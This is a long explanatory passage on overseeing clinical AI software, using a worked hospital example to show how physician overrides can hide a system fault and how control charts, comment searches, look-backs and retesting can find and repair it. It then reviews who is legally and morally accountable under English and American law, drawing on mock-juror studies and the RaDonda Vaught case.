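Utah has set an explicit standard for a newer pilot, in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, on a weekly basis, then check at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the AI can move to the next phase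 only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", meaning patients who aren't eligible for the drug and need a physician immediately. Doctronic's 91% would not meet the 95% threshold.

Finding no missed hard stops is strong evidence only if the reviewed cases include enough hard stops. If the first 100 patients include five, software that misses 45% of hard stops would still have a one-in-20 chance of catching all five. Nolla could add test cases with known hard stops to better estimate the miss rate. Nolla's reviewers will be chosen more independently than Doctronic's were, since a physician chosen by Utah's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews.

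## How to find a system fault behind many corrections

Of the 10,000 heart tracings that Ashby General's software reads in a month, 400 come from patients with pacemakers, implanted devices that trigger heartbeats with small electrical pulses. The software labels 100 of these 400 wrongly. Doctors catch 60% of its errors and reject 2% of its correct labels, as they do with other tracings:

| | Pacemaker tracings | Other tracings | All |
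|---|---|---|---|
| Tracings | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Wrong labels from the software | 100 (25%) | 400 (4.2%) | 500 (5%) |
| Overrides | 66 (16.5%) | 424 (4.4%) | 490 (4.9%) |
| Reports still wrong afterwards | 52 (13%) | 368 (3.8%) | 420 (4.2%) |

A pacemaker patient's report is more than three times as likely to be wrong as anyone else's, but a manager who saw only the last column would have little reason to worry. The doctors missed 40 of the software's 100 errors, replaced six others with different wrong labels, and changed six correct labels to wrong ones.

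Suppose a settings change on 2 March caused a fault that nobody at Ashby knows about yet. The software now filters out the pacemakers' pulses as electrical noise, and it often labels the beats that follow them as an abnormal rhythm from the heart's lower chambers.

### How corrections hide the fault

If Ashby grades the software against the doctors' signed reports, every error a doctor missed counts as a correct answer. The software's error rate on pacemaker tracings then appears to be 16.5%, the share of labels that doctors changed, instead of the true 25%.

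Individual doctors see too few cases to notice a pattern. If 20 doctors share the work, each overrides about three pacemaker labels a month, along with 21 other labels. Once a doctor has corrected a label, her patient is safe, and she has other patients waiting.

Skilled staff can compensate for a fault until they leave. Suppose one cardiologist has been catching many of the pacemaker errors, and after she retires the remaining doctors catch only 30% of them. Overrides of pacemaker labels fall from 66 to 36 a month, while wrong reports rise from 52 to 79. A manager who watches only the override rate could conclude that the software has improved.

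Retraining the software on signed reports can make the fault permanent. A new version trained on one month's pacemaker tracings would be trained on 348 right labels and 52 wrong ones, and 40 of the wrong ones are the old version's errors that a doctor signed. Testing the new version on the same reports wouldn't reveal the problem, because software that labelled every pacemaker tracing correctly would score only 87%.

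### Workarounds on hospital wards

*Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) defines a workaround as a way to avoid or temporarily fix something that gets in the way of the work. An override is a proper use of a doctor's authority, but it becomes a workaround if she keeps correcting the same fault without telling anyone.

*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports that hospital staff rarely do more than work around a problem. Researchers watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors and 166 were problems such as missing supplies, broken equipment or wrong information. For 93% of the problems, the nurse did what her patient needed but neither mentioned the problem nor looked into its cause. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took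 several sets from another unit, which may have left that unit short.

The researchers counted any attempt to draw attention to a problem as an attempt at a lasting solution. Only 7% of responses met this lenient standard. In an earlier report on Tucker's research, the hospital changed its system only once to prevent a recurrence, according to PSQH's *ISMP*.

The nurses had understandable reasons for not reporting. They were already losing an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to such failures, and reporting one would have taken more time from patients. Seven of the nine nurses interviewed said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle. Nurses also tended to seek help from people they knew well, who couldn't always fix the cause. Staff who report every small failure may get a reputation as complainers. When one nurse called another unit's manager about a misplaced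 bed, she began by saying she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

The most experienced nurses were especially skilled at workarounds, according to the Harvard Gazette (2002), and Tucker said their hospitals had no mechanism for learning from individual failures.

Tucker and Edmondson chose every hospital except the first for its reputation for excellent nursing, so their figures don't describe hospitals in general. They also studied physical shortages more than software. Unlike borrowing linen, overriding software usually leaves a record, so a hospital can find a repeated fault even if nobody reports it, provided that somebody reads the log.

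### Faults that went unnoticed

At Partners HealthCare, an American hospital group, clinicians had described five faulty alerts in the comments they typed when overriding them. The faults came to light only because a student researcher reviewing overrides happened to notice the comments, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*. Nobody had been reading the comments to find faults. It isn't clear how long the faults had lasted or whether they harmed anyone.

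A much more dangerous case involved the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes operators who had grown used to frequent malfunctions that did patients no harm. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped during a treatment and displayed that it had given no dose. The operator pressed a key to continue, as operators often did, and pressed it again when the machine stopped again. The patient had received an overdose. Staff who correct wrong results can also come to see a fault as routine, although correcting a result differs from dismissing a warning.

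The five faults at Partners were among 68 alert malfunctions researchers had collected from American institutions. Users reported more of the 68 through channels such as the help desk than were found in any other way. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) identifies recurring causes, including updates to medical codes, software upgrades, moving alerts between computer systems, and mistakes in the original design. A hospital should therefore check its overrides after any such update, upgrade or move, even one that seems unrelated to the software being overridden.

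### A control chart for each group

A control chart helps to distinguish a real change in a rate from chance variation. The engineer Walter Shewhart developed it in the 1920s for factories. A hospital can use one by plotting its override rate each month around the usual rate, *p*, with limits three standard deviations above and below:

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of tracings in the month. If nothing has changed, only about one point in 370 should fall outside the limits.

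Suppose that before 2 March, Ashby's doctors overrode 4.4% of labels on pacemaker tracings and 4.4% of the rest. The charts would then show:

| Group | Tracings a month | Usual rate | Upper limit | Rate since the fault began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Pacemaker | 400 | 4.4% | 7.5% | 16.5% |
| Other | 9,600 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The overall rate stays below its limit because the fault raises it by only half a percentage point, but the pacemaker rate is more than twice its limit in the first month. Some charts also give an alarm when two of three consecutive months are more than two standard deviations from the usual rate. This rule would probably catch the overall rise within a few months, but staff would still have to work out which patients were affected.

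The usual override rate has to be calculated from data recorded before the fault began. If Ashby recalculated it in September from the previous six months, 16.5% would become the usual rate for pacemaker tracings and the alarm would stop. Ashby should also compare groups with each other, which can reveal faults that have existed since the software was installed. A group may have a high override rate because its tracings are hard to read, so Ashby should examine the tracings after an alarm before blaming the software.

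Hospitals can chart results by machine, site, software version, age, sex or any condition that might change the signal. The manufacturer may not have tested the system well in each of these groups. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) linked only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials and found that most available studies were observational, with limited subgroup analysis. A fault that affects one kind of patient may therefore first appear in ordinary use.

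Charting more groups produces more false alarms, although 40 charts checked monthly would produce only about one a year. Small groups are a bigger problem. With 20 tracings a month, the upper limit rises to 18%, and a fault like Ashby's would stay below it in more than half of months. Combining three months of data would catch the fault about four times in five, but patients would wait longer for the repair.

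Override charts also depend on people catching errors. If the wrong pacemaker labels looked plausible and doctors caught only 10% of them, they would override 16 of the 400 labels, or 4%. The chart would look normal even though a quarter of the labels were wrong. Auditors can look for such faults by rereading accepted labels. But a random sample of 300 would include only about 11 pacemaker tracings, so they need an extra sample from that group.

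As another safeguard, a hospital can chart the software's outputs. At Ashby, the share of pacemaker patients labelled with an abnormal rhythm would have jumped in March even if no doctor had objected. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, recommends tracking missing values and performance in subgroups along with override rates. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, researchers have not yet established which of these measures should trigger action. Three standard deviations is therefore a convention, and a hospital may want to tighten it where errors can kill.

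### Malfunctioning alerts at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has used its overrides to search for faults across a whole system. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff between January and June 2023, excluding those about drug allergies and drug combinations. Eleven of these alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

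The team first ranked the alerts by how often they fired and how quickly that number was changing. It then grouped the overrides by site, type of user and department and ranked the alerts again, which took longer but showed where a problem was concentrated. The numbers were stable for eight of the 11 alerts and had risen sharply for the other three. More than 30 experts, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff, then reviewed the top alerts together.

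Some of the causes were simple. An alert to check a patient's home medicines fired if physicians opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it, and staff overrode the alert 99% of the time. Another alert, about suicidal thoughts, relied on old diagnoses such as depression on the patient's problem list instead of the reason for admission.

The most revealing case was an alert that warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the infection. Its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, until it made up almost 10% of overridden alerts. The experts didn't recognise the alert, so the team set up two smaller groups. The technical group found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. The other group, which included clinicians from the site, learned that the hospital had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time. The alert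 also went to bedside nurses, many of them new, who thought monitoring isolation was the infection-control team's job. The researchers recommended sending the alert silently to that team.

The case shows that a change in hospital policy can make unchanged software malfunction, so checking the software's version history isn't enough. Mayo's search examined only overrides, so it couldn't find alerts that failed to fire. The study gives no override figures from after the redesign, so it doesn't show how much the redesign helped.

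A high override rate alone didn't mean an alert was broken. About half of the interruptions came from alerts tied to regulations or compliance, which staff may dismiss often but the hospital can't simply remove. Mayo considered it notable when an alert's frequency at least doubled. At Ashby, overrides of pacemaker labels rose from about 18 a month to 66, which would meet that test, but overrides of all labels rose by only 11%.

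### Searching the comments

Comments can explain a high override rate much faster than a chart can. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) followed up the chance discovery at Partners by checking every alert rule with at least ten override comments. They judged from a sample of comments that 62 of 120 rules were broken and another 13 could be improved.

The researchers then tested three ways for a computer to rank the rules so that the broken ones came first. Ranking by the number of comments did worse than random order, with only eight broken rules in the top 20. Searching the comments for words that suggested irritation put 16 in the top 20, and a simple statistical program trained on a sample of comments put 17 there. A hospital without specialist staff could run the word search.

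The researchers used the comments both to decide which rules were broken and to rank the rules, so the test doesn't measure how well the method finds faults that clinicians didn't notice or mention. The method also depends on people writing useful comments, which few did at the two Riyadh hospitals. Even some of the readable comments there, such as "allowed by doctor", would not have helped anyone find a fault.

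Even useful comments may not reach the right person. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found that many of the reasons clinicians could choose from hospitals' menus were that the alert was inaccurate. With some other reasons, the clinician left the decision to another person, who often couldn't see the reason. Aaron and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring all override comments if possible. At Ashby, a monthly search might find a dozen comments that mention "paced" or "pacemaker", and a technician could look up those tracings the same day.

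The fault may also lie in how people work around the system. With dispensing cabinets, "override" means taking out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of studies of these cabinets, links frequent overrides to late prescriptions, queues and confusion about the rules. Asking nurses why they need each override could help managers find these causes, which a software repair alone wouldn't fix.

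### Training AI on overrides

Some developers also want to train the system on its users' overrides. Singh and colleagues propose treating each override as a clinician's preference for one action over another. Companies already train chatbots on similar preferences from human raters. A clinician's choice could be more informative than a rater's, because clinicians know medicine and the system can later record what happened to the patient.

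An override is hard to interpret because it can mean several things. In the paper's example, a system recommends a heart-failure drug that would help the patient. If 35 of 50 doctors decline because they have never started anyone on it, a system that only counts acceptances and overrides will stop recommending a good treatment. The paper calls this "suppression bias". Acceptances can mislead too, since a doctor who accepts 95% of recommendations out of habit provides almost no evidence that any of them is right.

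They propose handling overrides according to their cause. If the doctor knew a fact that the system lacked, developers should add that kind of information to the system's data. A true clinical disagreement should lead to a change in the recommendation. Developers should keep overrides due to lack of time out of the training data, and doctors who override because of inexperience should get support.

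The system also gives more weight to skilled doctors. Let *R*(*r*) be the value of its recommendation and *R*(*a*) the value of the doctor's alternative. The chance that she prefers her alternative is

*P* = σ(β × [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*r*)]),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β increases with her skill in that area. Suppose her alternative is better by one unit. At β = 0 she chooses it half the time, so her choice is no better than a coin toss. At β = 1 she chooses it 73% of the time, and at β = 3, 95%. The system should therefore learn much more from a choice made at β = 3.

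But doctors don't label their overrides as inexperience or habit, so the system has to infer the reason and estimate each doctor's skill. It does this by training one model of good recommendations and another of doctors' abilities, and using each to help correct the other. If most doctors share the software's mistake, the few who override it could look unskilled. Patients' outcomes might eventually correct this, but an outcome can have many causes besides the disputed decision.

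A doctor paid for each service may refer a patient to a specialist partly because the visit brings in money. Singh and colleagues account for this by including the payment contract in the value of each action. That helps explain the doctor's behaviour, but it is a questionable basis for a recommendation, because the best treatment for a patient shouldn't depend on how her doctor is paid.

Until published results answer these objections, it is safer to use overrides to choose which cases experts review, and to train only on labels they confirm. Two cardiologists could independently reread Ashby's 400 pacemaker tracings in about 27 hours of combined work. The new version would then learn from their confirmed labels instead of 52 wrong reports.

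### Reproducing the fault and limiting the harm

Once a chart or comment points to pacemakers, Ashby should try to reproduce the fault by running, for example, 200 stored pacemaker tracings through a test copy of the software, first with the old settings and then with the new ones. If about eight labels are wrong with the old settings and 50 with the new, the new settings are almost certainly the cause. The testers should change only one thing at a time and include some tracings from patients without pacemakers for comparison. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor will have to restore the old version for the test.

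If the settings make no difference, the testers can check the recording machines, the data feed and the way staff use the system. They shouldn't leave patients at risk while they look for the exact cause.

Ashby can limit the harm by hiding the software's labels for pacemaker tracings and sending those tracings to a cardiologist. This would take about 13 hours a month, at two minutes per tracing. Switching off the software would also remove its labels from the other 9,600 tracings, about 96% of which it labels correctly. Switching it off would make sense if Ashby couldn't tell which patients were affected, or if a single error could quickly kill someone. Ashby could also restore the old settings, but someone should first find out why the hospital changed them.

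Somebody needs the authority to suspend the software at once, including at weekends. *Who's really in the loop?*, a 2026 article in The Lancet, argues for community-owned governance with the power to suspend harmful systems. A community board could make the hospital less likely to protect its own investment, but the board may take days to meet. A sensible arrangement would let the doctor on duty suspend the software temporarily and let the board decide when to turn it back on.

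### Looking back and telling patients

Restricting the software protects new patients, but Ashby also has to find those whom the fault has already affected. Suppose it discovers the fault at the end of August, after six months. A look-back would have to cover these tracings:

| What the doctor did | Pacemaker tracings | Reports still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the label | 2,004 | 240 |
| Overrode the label | 396 | 72 |
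| Total | 2,400 | 312 |

If Ashby searched only the overrides, it would miss 240 of the 312 wrong reports. The accepted labels are also more likely to have affected treatment, because no doctor questioned them. Rereading all 2,400 tracings would take about 80 hours. The reviewers should begin with patients who started, stopped or changed a treatment soon after the tracing.

The search must include patients whose records don't mention a pacemaker, since another hospital may have implanted one. Ashby can look for the suspicious label in everyone's tracings, including those of patients with implanted defibrillators, which can also pace the heart. It should also reread a sample from January and February, in case the fault began before the settings changed.

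Staff should correct wrong reports as reviewers find them, along with any copies in lists of diagnoses, referral letters and other hospitals' records. If a drug may be harming a patient, staff should tell the patient's current doctor first, without waiting for the whole look-back to finish.

Every patient with a wrong report should receive a letter, even if their treatment didn't change, because the label may have reached a record that Ashby can't see. The letter should explain what was wrong, whether it affected their care and whom they can contact. It should also tell them to speak to a doctor before stopping a drug, since some heart drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) proposes that hospitals plan this communication and a route to redress as part of adopting AI. Without a plan, staff would have to decide during an incident who writes to patients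 and who pays for repeat tests.

The manufacturer should hear about the fault as soon as Ashby has reproduced it, because other hospitals may use the same settings. A useful report includes the software version, the settings, the error rates before and after the change, and example tracings with the patients' names removed. The next section covers what the law requires hospitals and manufacturers to report.

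### Repairing and retesting the software

The repair should let the software recognise pacemaker pulses again. The testers should use tracings that the developers didn't use for the repair, and decide in advance what result would be good enough. If the new version mislabels 16 of 400 fresh pacemaker tracings, its true error rate is probably between 2.5% and 6.4%. That is far below 25% but doesn't prove that the software is as accurate as it was before March.

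They should also retest the software on other patient groups, because a filter that lets pacemaker pulses through may also let through more noise. The software could then do better on pacemaker tracings but worse on tracings from patients with a tremor.

Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden have developed AEGIS, a set of rules for deciding whether a retrained version of a system is fit for use. According to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report, the rules allow four decisions: approve the new version, approve it with conditions, send it for clinical review, or reject it. A separate alarm can signal that the version already in use needs closer examination, which is useful because rejecting a faulty update doesn't make the old version safe.

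Doctors need to know when the repair is complete, because after months of wrong pacemaker labels they may still distrust the labels. If they rejected 10% of the correct ones after the repair, they would introduce about 38 errors a month while fixing about nine. Ashby should show them the new test results and check whether their override rate returns to about 4.4%.

Somebody also has to keep watching the software after it goes back into use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. Yesil doesn't name the review, and his headline overstates the finding, because a hospital may have arrangements that its published study doesn't mention. Still, hospitals seem to have few published examples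 to copy. Ashby could start by giving one doctor and one technician a few paid hours each month to read the charts and comments, with the authority to ask for a test whenever a group looks wrong.

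## Who is accountable for an override or a missed one

Over six months, Ashby General sent out 312 wrong reports on patients with pacemakers. The doctors had accepted labels they could have checked. The hospital had changed the software's settings and had not read the override log, and the manufacturer had sold a noise filter that could hide a pacemaker's pulses. A patient harmed by one of these reports would want to know who is accountable.

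### Duties of the doctor, hospital, manufacturer and regulator

A doctor who accepts or overrides an output owes the patient reasonable care in that decision. She should look at the evidence, stay within her competence and record what she did. She should also report any fault she notices in the system, but nobody can expect her to recognise one from the three pacemaker labels she overrides in a month.

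The hospital chooses the software and decides how many tracings each doctor reads. According to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, healthcare organisations may share liability if they use unsafe or untested tools, train staff poorly or provide too little oversight. Dennstädt and colleagues add that staff who oversee a high-risk system under the EU AI Act must have the authority and technical means to switch it off. Only the hospital can give staff that authority and those means.

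The manufacturer has to test the product, state its limits and investigate complaints. Because it hears from many hospitals, it may recognise a fault that looks like a rare accident to each one. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, which reports the heart-sound trial, suggests that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability, since they may be better placed to detect malfunctions than physicians working under time pressure.

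The regulator decides which products may be sold and can order a warning or recall. Patients can seldom win damages from it, so it answers mainly to legislators and the public.

One party's failure doesn't excuse another's. If Ashby gave its doctors ten seconds to read each tracing, a court could hold both the hospital and a careless doctor liable for the same injury. The manufacturer might blame Ashby for changing the settings, and Ashby might reply that the manufacturer's instructions didn't cover pacemakers.

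### The four cases under English law

In England, a patient who sues for negligence over a wrong diagnosis has to prove that the doctor fell below a reasonable standard and that this probably caused the harm. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor meets the standard if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies these tests to diagnostic software. Part of the analysis is a proposal, because English courts haven't settled when a doctor must follow such software.

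Suppose Ashby is in England. Its 1,000 monthly head scans would divide like this:

| Case | Scans | Diagnostic errors left | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right output accepted | 925 | None | Usually nobody |
| Wrong output accepted | 10 | 5 missed bleeds, 5 false reports | Doctor, hospital, possibly manufacturer |
| Right output overridden | 5 | 5 missed bleeds | Doctor and hospital |
| Wrong output overridden | 60 | None | Usually nobody |

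The hospital appears beside the doctor because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence, even if it did nothing wrong itself.

When a doctor accepts a correct output, a legal claim can still arise over something other than the diagnosis, such as a flag that went unread for hours or a failure to explain the treatment's risks.

As an example of a missed override, Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because a tool failed to flag a brain tumour. If NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the English health service, had recommended the tool and the doctor used it as intended, her reliance on it would ordinarily be reasonable. Her reliance would be harder to defend if the patient's symptoms pointed to a tumour, or if nobody had validated the tool for patients like this one. The manufacturer might also be liable for a defective product, but English law is unclear on whether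 software supplied on its own counts as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026.

A false override is the most uncomfortable case for the doctor, because the patient's lawyer can point to the correct answer she rejected. Berz argues that this alone doesn't make her negligent. She could have a duty to follow the output only if the software was lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as NICE had endorsed it, and she could understand in clinical terms why it gave its answer. Even then, she could depart from it for a good clinical reason. The patient would also have to show that the software was better than this doctor in this case, not just better than the average doctor, and that following it would probably have prevented the harm.

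Overriding a wrong output usually protects the patient if the replacement is right. A doctor who replaces one wrong label with another is accountable for the new one, as she would be for any other diagnosis.

Correct overrides can also increase the hospital's exposure to liability. Berz notes that claimants can use data on repeated similar failures to show that a risk was knowable. After doctors overrode 66 pacemaker labels over several months, Ashby would struggle to argue that the next wrong label was unforeseeable.

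American states judge the doctor's care against customary practice or against what a reasonable physician would do, and a jury usually decides after hearing experts from both sides. German courts rely heavily on independent experts they appoint. American device makers have an extra defence, because in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices have reached the market by a quicker route that generally doesn't give this protection.

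### Mock jurors and rejected advice

There are few real cases to study, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

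Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American and German adults and with German physicians, who stood in for court experts. These are the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning a more reasonable decision:

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
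|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

The table separates the effect of the dose from the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, Americans rated a doctor 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whether or not that dose was standard. In 2023, the difference was 0.42 points, so the penalty for overriding the AI had shrunk by about two-thirds. The studies recruited and screened participants differently, so this may not reflect a change in public opinion.

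Following normal practice did not clearly protect an American doctor who overrode unusual advice and gave the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues call accepting and rejecting unusual advice statistically equivalent, but their test ruled out only medium or larger differences. In a small group of 248 German physicians, the AI's support mattered more when the dose was non-standard, though the difference could be due to chance.

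### Radiologists who miss what AI flagged

Jurors may judge a radiologist more harshly for missing a brain bleed if an AI system had flagged it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient sued. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

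Telling participants about the AI's error rate made them more lenient toward the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. Ashby's audit could therefore matter in court, because a juror who knows that 40% of the hospital's bleeding flags are false may better understand why a radiologist dismissed one.

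Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later study by the same research group, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty if she read the scan once, after the flag, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. With about 140 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be 11 to 33 percentage points.

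The extra reading didn't help the patient in this scenario, since the radiologist missed the bleed both times. In the heart-sound trial, judging first didn't improve physicians' accuracy either. A hospital that adopts this workflow to reduce its legal risk should check separately whether the workflow catches more errors.

### What vignettes can't show about verdicts

Participants in these experiments read a page of text and tick a box, while real jurors see witnesses, hear experts contradict each other, receive a judge's instructions and argue with one another. Most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury. In England, a judge normally decides a negligence claim without a jury, so these experiments provide little evidence about English verdicts.

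The experiments also begin after the harm has happened. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's legal risk depends on both the chance of harm and the chance that a court blames her for it. Suppose she would lose three-quarters of lawsuits over a harmful rejection and half of those over a harmful acceptance. Rejecting the advice would still be legally safer if it were less than two-thirds as likely to hurt the patient as accepting it. Even setting aside what she owes the patient, a doctor who is confident that an output is wrong shouldn't follow it for legal protection.

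One chemotherapy case and a few radiology cases can't represent all of medicine. The experiments show that an AI's opinion can change how people judge a doctor, but the percentages don't predict how often doctors will lose lawsuits.

### Public reactions to the hospital

Two other experiments examined how people judge the hospital. In Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, 299 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom, considered a missed diagnosis by a physician, an AI system or both together. On average, they rated the hospital's responsibility at 4.67 when the physician had worked alone, 5.10 when the physician and AI had worked together and 5.80 when the AI had worked alone. They were also more likely to say they would complain or sue when AI was involved.

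The second experiment, with 602 people, compared three ways of working together. Higher numbers again mean a stronger reaction:

| Who made the diagnosis | Hospital responsible | Would complain | Would take legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Both, "autonomous" | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Both, "sequential" | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Both, "interactive" | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
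| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Blame and complaints came close to the level for a physician alone only when the physician worked interactively with the AI. The difference in legal action between this arrangement and AI alone could have been due to chance. The Institute of Metabolic Science at Cambridge, where some of the researchers work, takes this as support for having physicians visibly review and interpret the AI's recommendations. A physician who only passes on the output does little for the hospital's reputation.

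These ratings concern the hospital, so they don't show whether participants blamed the physician more when she was more involved. A hospital could reduce its exposure by putting a doctor between the software and the patient, and the doctor could be blamed instead.

### The dispute over "clinician in the loop"

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *Clinician in the loop*, published in The BMJ. They argue that requiring a clinician to approve AI outputs moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In their example, an endocrinologist performing a thyroid ultrasound sees a nodule that she judges to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

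If the clinician accepts the AI's output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, justify not doing a biopsy and reassure the patient. She may also be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. Ordering the biopsy is easier for her, but the patient bears the consequences. Grayson Baird, who co-authored the radiology experiments, warns in Penn State's account that bias against disagreeing with AI leads to extra tests, anxiety and expense.

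Toro-Tobon and his colleagues also say that clinicians don't have the time or the insight into a "black box" to be the final guarantors of its safety. They are more concerned about tools that regulators often don't review, such as locally built risk scores and general-purpose language models. If nobody else has tested the tool, the doctor may be the only safeguard.

A defender of clinician oversight could reply that, on Berz's account, the law requires the doctor only to act reasonably, and much of the burden of justifying the software falls on the bodies that approve and endorse it. Keeping the doctor responsible for her decision also leaves the hospital and the manufacturer responsible for theirs. And the endocrinologist who has examined the patient needs the authority to say that this nodule is a cyst, because otherwise the patient would have the biopsy whatever the doctor's opinion. In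 the London screening study, arbitrators dismissed some cancers when they overrode the system, but they prevented far more unnecessary recalls.

This is a good argument for letting clinicians override, but it doesn't justify relying on them as the main protection against faulty software. It also assumes that courts will treat a reasonable override fairly, and the mock-juror results give doctors some reason to doubt that. A hospital could reduce this doubt by stating in advance that it will defend staff who override for a documented clinical reason, and by measuring the software's errors itself.

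### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though that person had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and gave less attention to how automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

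Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe how a clinic could create the same problem. It buys a system that detects sepsis and reassigns its physicians to checking the outputs. Because checking is quicker than a full assessment, the clinic also gives each physician more patients. The physicians soon have time only to click "accept", but their names are on every decision. Giorgetti and colleagues call a person in this position a "liability sponge", another of Elish's terms, which she coined with Tim Hwang.

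The idea doesn't excuse every human mistake. A radiologist who has ten minutes, a clear image and no distractions has real control over her report and should answer for it. To judge whether blame is fair, an investigator needs to know what the person could see, how much time she had, and what would have happened to her if she had disagreed.

### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

The best-known criminal case about a hospital override involved a drug-dispensing cabinet, not AI. On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to fetch the sedative Versed for a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey. The cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, so it didn't appear when she searched. According to the University of Florida (2022), she then used the override, typed "VE" and selected the first drug that appeared, which was vecuronium,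 a drug that paralyses the muscles. Murphey died the next day.

A cabinet override bypasses a restriction on access to a drug, whereas a radiologist who dismisses a flag rejects a judgement about her patient.

Vaught told the nursing board that Vanderbilt staff used cabinet overrides every day and couldn't get a bag of fluids without one (KFF Health News, *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*). She said caring for Murphey had taken at least 20 overrides in three days (Becker's Hospital Review, *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*). A nurse educator from the unit also testified that overrides were common because the cabinets were often slow (Advisory Board, 2022). But the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the technical problems weeks before the death.

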